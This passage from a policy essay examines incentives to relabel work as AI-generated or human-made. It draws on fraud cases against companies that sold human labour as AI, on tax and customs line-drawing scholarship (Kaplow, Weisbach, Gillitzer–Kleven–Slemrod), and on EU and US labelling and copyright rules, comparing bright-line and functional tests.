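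Companies also engage in reverse relabeling, presenting human work as AI, because investors and customers will pay more for it. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases on any shopping site. The indictment alleges that the app completed effectively none of the purchases automatically and that workers in the Philippines filled in the forms by hand.

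Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in January 2025 that Presto had claimed the system eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders still needed a person's help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because Presto had cooperated and was in financial difficulty.

Other companies advertised more AI than they used but had no hidden workforce. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia had told clients that it used machine learning to analyse their personal data and choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never built that capability.

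Secretly using people to imitate software is easier to expose than secretly using a chatbot, because the company may have hundreds of workers who could talk to journalists, as well as payroll records. Journalists had reported on the human labour behind both Nate and Presto before the authorities acted. Delphia had no such workforce, and its clients had no obvious way to tell from their returns whether an algorithm had used their data.

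In all of these cases, the authorities relied on ordinary securities and fraud law and did not need a special rule about AI. Those laws apply when a company misleads people about something important to them. A startup that openly says its staff complete most orders while it develops the software has not misled anyone.

Jones Day (2026) notes that a directors' liability policy may cover investigations and lawsuits over overstated AI capabilities. If a company's policy excludes claims arising from the use of AI, its best argument for coverage may be that it never used any, which is also what the investors suing it are trying to prove.

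## How bright-line and functional tests compare across the cases

The table lists the cases by the rule or belief that gave people a reason to relabel. "Measured" means researchers counted or estimated something across many products, people or documents. "Single cases" means courts, officials or journalists described particular incidents. "Predicted" means the incentive exists but nobody has shown that people act on it.

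| Case | Trigger | Type of test | Gain from relabeling | Cheapest way to relabel | Who can check | What was observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's vans | Van not mainly designed to carry people | List of features, then functional | Duty of 2.5%, not 25% | Fit seats and scrap them at the port | Customs officers | Single case: Ford did this for years |
| Marvel figures | Doll representing only a human being | Bright line, with judgement at the edges | Duty of 6.8%, not 12% | Argue that the figure is not human | Anyone who looks at it | Single case: the importer argued openly and won |
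| Japanese cars | Weight class | Bright line | Easier fuel target | Add a few kilograms | The regulator | Measured: about 10% of models gained weight |
| Drug analogues | Similarity to a listed drug | Functional | A legal product | Alter the molecule | Chemists, who may disagree | Single cases: makers kept changing ingredients |
| Tax shelters | No economic substance | Functional | Less tax | Stage some business activity | Tax inspectors and courts | Single case: a six-day company. Predicted: staged activity |
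| Couriers and app drivers | Employee status | Many factors, then the ABC test | Lower employment costs | Reword the contract | Courts, using company records | Single cases: Dynamex converted its drivers, and app companies won an exemption |
| US copyright | More than trivial AI material | Functional | Certificate with no exclusion | Leave the disclaimer blank | An opponent in a lawsuit | Predicted |
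| Platform labels | A mark, a detector's result or a declaration | Mostly bright line | Larger audience | Remove the mark or say nothing | Anyone with suitable software | Measured: many AI posts lack labels. Reasons unknown |
| EU text label | AI text without human review | Functional | No visible label | Approve drafts unread | Inspectors, using the publisher's records | Predicted |
| Academic journals | AI use beyond light editing | Functional | Less suspicion from reviewers | Say nothing | Almost nobody | Measured: few disclosures. Predicted: hidden AI drafts |
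| New York hiring | Score outweighs every other criterion | Bright line | No audit | Lower the stated weight | The employer, unless the city inspects | Measured: few published audits. Predicted: adjusted weights |
| EU automated decisions | Decision based solely on automation | Functional | Fewer duties to the person affected | Add a nominal reviewer | Courts and regulators | Single case: Uber's largely symbolic reviewers |
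| AI insurance exclusions | Loss arising out of AI | Functional | The insurer pays | Call the mistake human | The insurer, in a dispute | Predicted |
| Denied recordings | Belief that AI made the recording | None | Support, or fewer questions in court | Call it a deepfake | Experts and courts | Measured: denials worked against text, hardly against video. Single cases too |
| Human work sold as AI | Belief that AI did the work | None | Investment and customers | Hide the workers | Staff, journalists and regulators | Single cases: Presto and, allegedly, Nate |

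The type of test explains surprisingly little of the variation across these cases. Ford met a list of features with disposable seats, and companies could influence the result of California's old many-factor test by rewording contracts. What people had to do to cross the line seems to explain more. Ford had to buy seats and the carmakers had to add weight, so an outsider could see or measure the change. Under most of the AI rules, someone can cross the line by leaving a box blank or clicking a button, and any records are in their own files. The cases can't test this explanation, because they aren't a random sample and many came to light only because an official or a journalist noticed something.

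### The cost of writing, learning and applying a test

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when a law's content is decided. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule because lawmakers decide what it requires before anyone drives, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard because a court decides what it required afterwards. A bright-line test is a simple rule, and a functional test is usually a standard. But rules can also be complex. The American ban on fentanyl's chemical relatives, for example, is a rule even though it covers thousands of substances.

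Rules typically cost more to write, since somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to learn, because people have to predict what a court will decide, and more to apply, because the court has to work out the answer for each dispute. If W is the cost of writing the law, L the cost of learning it for each of n people, and A the cost of applying it in each of m disputes, the total is

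W + nL + mA.

With some invented figures, the choice depends on how often the question comes up:

| | W | L | A | Total for 20,000 people and 50 disputes | Total for 200,000 people and 500 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | $2 million | $5 | $1,000 | $2.15 million | $3.5 million |
| Standard | $200,000 | $50 | $20,000 | $2.2 million | $20.2 million |

People now face questions about AI use constantly, which favours rules. But lawmakers may have to incur W again whenever the technology changes. The Copyright Office limited its conclusion about prompts to the technology then available, and a precise rule about prompts might have needed rewriting every year or two. The Office and the European Commission have both compromised by adding worked examples to a functional test, which lowers L for anyone whose work resembles one of the examples.

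American legislators are trying both bright-line and functional tests, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). Many bills, including ones in Mississippi and New York, cover anything "generated in whole or in part" with AI. Others cover only content that AI has "substantially altered" so that a "reasonable observer" could not tell whether it was real. Some, including one in Congress, do not define the covered content. The phrase "in whole or in part" is easy to learn, but it could cover a photograph from which AI removed one speck of dust. Meta's first label was too broad in the same way.

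Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is. This helps those who want to comply, but it does less about a publisher that doesn't, because the inspector doesn't know, as the publisher does, how long an editor spent on an article. Such a publisher can argue about what counts as review if the rule is a standard. A bright line gives it less to argue about, but it can still lie about the deciding fact.

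### Lines between close substitutes

Until the late 1990s, the US Treasury used four features to decide whether many businesses were corporations, which paid an extra layer of tax, or partnerships, which did not. The features included central management and unlimited life, and a business with at least three of the four counted as a corporation. Weisbach (1999), in *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law*, describes how easily lawyers got round this test. A company could avoid "unlimited life" by providing that it would dissolve if a member died or withdrew, while allowing the other members to agree to carry on. Businesses paid for this advice and reorganised themselves, and the government collected no tax in return.

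The Treasury dropped the four features and moved the line, roughly, to whether the public could trade shares in the business. A company that needs outside investors cannot easily give up public trading. The Treasury replaced a vaguer test with a bright line because the line was harder to avoid, whereas for drugs Congress had replaced a list with a test of substance. Weisbach reports signs that the Treasury's change cost more revenue than officials expected, partly because some companies arranged to count as corporations abroad and partnerships at home.

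Weisbach blames the old test on a habit of looking for the essential meaning of words such as "corporation". That meaning is least clear in borderline cases, where officials most need it, and it may have nothing to do with the tax's purpose. Officials could easily make the same mistake with the term "AI-generated".

His alternative is to ask what people will switch to. If the government taxes butter but not margarine, shoppers buy margarine they like less, and the government loses revenue. Weisbach draws on a model by the economist Alan Auerbach, in which the tax on butter, *b*, is fixed and the best tax on margarine, *m*, is

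m = b × (cross-elasticity ÷ own elasticity).

The cross-elasticity is the percentage rise in margarine sales when butter's price rises by 1%, and the own elasticity is the percentage fall when margarine's price rises by 1%. If butter carries a 20% tax and the elasticities are 0.8 and 1.6, the best tax on margarine is 10%. The more readily shoppers switch between the two, the closer the tax rates should be.

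A law with only two categories cannot set a rate in between. Weisbach (2000), in *An Efficiency Analysis of the Line Drawing in the Tax Law*, concludes that such a law should generally put an item in the same category as its closest substitutes, often even if this extends an inefficient tax.

By that measure, the border between AI-generated and AI-assisted work is a poor place to draw a line. A writer can rework a chatbot's draft, or a chatbot can rework the writer's, and either way the result may be much the same article for much the same effort. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) go further in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, arguing that human and AI contributions can become so entangled that nobody can reliably attribute a particular element to either. This is probably true of many long exchanges with a chatbot, but not of all AI work. In the *Zarya* comic, the Copyright Office had no trouble separating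 Kashtanova's text from Midjourney's pictures.

Weisbach was mainly concerned with distinctions that have no clear purpose, or whose purpose does not settle borderline cases. Copyright's preference for human authors has a purpose, so showing that two articles are close substitutes for readers is not enough to show that the law should treat them alike.

### Where people pile up

In *A Characteristics Approach to Optimal Taxation*, Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod ask where a government should put the line between two tax rates if it can set only two. In their model, this line, called a characteristic notch, doesn't affect people who would have bought a good below it, and those who want far more of the taxed characteristic pay the higher rate. Those in between buy goods right at the line, so goods bunch there, as Japan's cars did, leaving a gap just above it. American arrow makers produced 17.9-inch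 shafts when a tax began at 18 inches. After Chile raised its tax on cars, firms began to sell panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back.

Suppose a magazine pays a €100 bonus for any article with no more than 30% AI text, and rewriting costs the author €4 for each percentage point removed. An author whose draft is 50% AI text will spend €80 to reach 30% and collect the bonus. At 60%, rewriting would cost €120, more than the bonus is worth. The cost equals the bonus at 55%, so the magazine will receive almost no articles between 30% and 55%. If 200 drafts would otherwise have been spread evenly over that range, their authors will spend about €10,000 in total on rewriting. With only ten such drafts, the total would be about €500.

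This is why, other things being equal, Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod recommend putting the line where few people will be tempted to cross it. Such places are hard to find with AI. A line at "any AI use" separates writers who use a grammar checker from those who don't, and both groups are large. Deezer's line at *fully* AI-generated music may be better placed, because someone who uploads thousands of generated songs would lose much of what they save by using AI if they recorded a real singer for each one.

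### One health article under four rules

Suppose a cardiologist asks a chatbot for a 1,200-word article about blood-pressure tablets. She checks every claim and rewrites about half the sentences. She illustrates the article with a realistic AI-generated picture of a patient at a pharmacy counter, which she leaves unchanged. Her clinic in Dublin publishes the page, takes legal responsibility for it and gives its contact details. She also registers the article and picture in the United States and offers a version to a medical journal.

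| Rule | Text | Picture | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright registration | Partly AI: she claims her revisions and disclaims the rest | AI: she disclaims it | Who determined the expression |
| EU exception for reviewed text | No label | Not covered by the exception | Whether a qualified person checked the substance and someone is responsible |
| EU image marking | Not covered by this duty | AI: the generator's provider marks the file | What the system produced |
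| A typical journal policy | AI-generated: she discloses it | AI-generated: she discloses it, if the journal accepts such pictures | Whether AI generated the material |

The clinic probably has to put a visible label on the picture too, because readers could mistake it for a photograph. The doctor's approval doesn't remove this duty, since the exception for human review covers only text. Readers would see an AI label on the picture and none on the article, although AI supplied the first version of both. If she had used an icon-sized drawing of a heart, even the hidden mark would have been unnecessary, because the European Commission excludes icon-scale graphics from the marking duty.

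The chatbot's provider had its own duty to mark the draft, and the Commission's guidelines count a mixture of human and AI material as synthetic content. The clinic's unlabelled article may therefore still carry a watermark.

All of these labels would be accurate, but a researcher who compared the clinic's unlabelled page with the journal declaration might suspect the doctor of relabeling. Studies that look for relabeling by comparing what people say in different places need to allow for truthful answers that vary with the question asked.

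The labels also depend on the order of work. If the doctor writes the first draft and the chatbot then rewrites half of it for readability, the final article could be almost the same. She could register her own draft first and disclaim nothing, and some journals would treat the chatbot's help as editing. But if she had checked the facts before the chatbot rewrote it, the clinic would need a label or a second review.

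### A slope instead of a jump

*Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (Fox and Goldin, 2020) contrasts notches like these with sliding scales, which remove the jump. The magazine could reduce its bonus by €4 for each percentage point of AI text above 30%, reaching zero at 55%. The author with the 50% draft would then receive €20 without rewriting. Under the original bonus she would also have ended up with €20, after spending €80 of the €100 on rewriting, so the sliding scale saves the magazine €80 and leaves her no worse off.

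Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod prove more generally that the best tax has no notches if a government can set as many different rates as it likes. They add that real governments cannot set unlimited rates, and that with only two rates a notch is usually worth accepting.

AI origin is especially unsuited to a scale because nobody can measure it. A scale requires a quantity rather than the single fact about the article that a line requires, and it isn't clear whether "50% AI" should refer to words, ideas or hours of work. An author could also claim 35% instead of 50%, which the magazine would find even harder to check than a claim to have used no AI. The copyright disclaimer avoids this problem because it limits the claim to the human part without quantifying it, and in a dispute a court can decide about the passages that matter. The magazine might also prefer the original bonus if it wants human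 sentences, since the sliding scale leaves it with more AI text.

### Putting the duty on the toolmaker

The EU, China and California all require companies that provide generative AI to mark its output. These companies usually gain little from hiding the origin of a particular article, and there are far fewer providers than users to inspect. A company also can't easily stop being a provider without leaving the business. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that offers its system in the EU is a provider wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A firm that modifies someone else's system and puts it into service under its own name also becomes a provider.

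Users can still choose their tools, and someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer can often switch off the code that adds the watermark. People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to do this, so the watermarks would mainly identify people who did not mind being identified. The duty also doesn't solve the cardiologist's problem, because a watermark does not show that a doctor checked the text. Watermarks are worth having as evidence, but they are a weak basis for penalizing users.

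### Making one side prove it

A rule about AI could presume that nobody reviewed an article unless the publisher can show otherwise, similar to California's presumption about employees and Europe's about defective products.

A presumption of AI use could do more harm than good when applied to individual writers. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 articles, of which 20 are AI-generated, and treats every article as AI-generated unless the author can produce earlier drafts. If one in ten human writers has kept no drafts, the magazine will wrongly reject 98 human articles to catch at most 20 AI ones. It may not catch those either, since a chatbot can quickly produce convincing "earlier drafts". The case for the presumption is much better when it applies to an employer, a lender or a large publisher, because they can plan their record-keeping and a forged record would usually require several employees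 to keep quiet.

### Judging deception or harm instead

Lawmakers can also leave origin out of the test, as the EU's Digital Services Act does in one provision on very large platforms and search engines. According to the European Commission, the provision concerns images, audio and video that falsely appear authentic, whether made with AI or any other tool. Claiming that a fake photograph was made by hand would therefore not exempt it.

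Some recent scholarship favours this approach. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that platforms should apply the same moderation policy to potentially harmful content whether a person or AI produced it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) calls the vagueness of "AI" a red herring, since laws on negligence, consumer protection and deceptive practices already apply to AI companies. The American cases against companies that exaggerated their use of AI support this, because the authorities needed no special statute.

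Scholars also disagree about labels. According to *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Chomanski and Lauwaert (2025) argue that the law should never require labels on AI-generated political content, partly because governments could abuse the power. Fisher (2025), by contrast, wants AI content clearly labelled and argues that text a user generates with a chatbot is not fully the user's own speech, because the model makes many of the detailed choices. That is a reason to care about origin even when the text is accurate and harmless.

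*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms, recommends explicit rules on who owns AI content, who is liable for it and who may profit from it. Few of the platforms studied had policies on ownership and authorship, and their labelling systems varied widely. This shows that platforms lack guidance, but not that the guidance has to treat AI content differently. A rule could state who is liable for a false post, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

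A more serious limitation of a law against deception is that it usually works after the event. Somebody has to notice that the article about blood-pressure tablets was wrong, and by then a patient may have taken the wrong dose. A label or a duty to review can apply before anyone is hurt. General law is also slow to deal with large numbers of articles. If a site published 200 unchecked articles a day, a regulator would have to investigate them one at a time, while a reader who saw a label could be cautious about all of them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* says some new laws may be needed but argues that they should be narrow. Its example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on the ozone layer, under which scientific panels regularly reviewed progress and proposed amendments.

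### The same responsibility for both

The most direct way to remove the incentive to relabel is to treat both categories the same, as California did by barring defendants from blaming an autonomous AI. Relabeling then brings no benefit, so lawmakers need neither a detector nor a definition of "AI-generated".

Mukherjee and Chang would extend this principle from liability to copyright and patents. They would treat human and AI contributions as equivalent where nobody can tell who contributed what, even after reasonable efforts to keep records. The person who directed the work would own the copyright, and businesses would be liable for certain harms without proof of fault. They present this as a practical default and do not claim that people and machines have the same moral status. A precedent is the law that gives electronic signatures the same validity as signatures on paper.

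Equal treatment works well for liability, because a scald from a boiler hurts just as much whether a clerk or a program missed the inspection. It is harder to defend for copyright, because it would give a reward meant for human authors to people who did not earn it. A company could generate a million pictures over a weekend and own them all, unless a court decided that typing short prompts was not enough direction. That decision would bring back much of the test that Mukherjee and Chang want to avoid. Their condition also gives people whose work is mostly AI-generated an incentive to mix the human and AI contributions until nobody can separate them.

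Buyers, readers and competition judges may also care about origin for its own sake. A prize for drawing would lose its point if the winner had only described the picture to a generator. Organisers can sometimes verify origin by having the finalists draw under supervision. This is practical for a dozen finalists but not for every work that someone wants to register for copyright.
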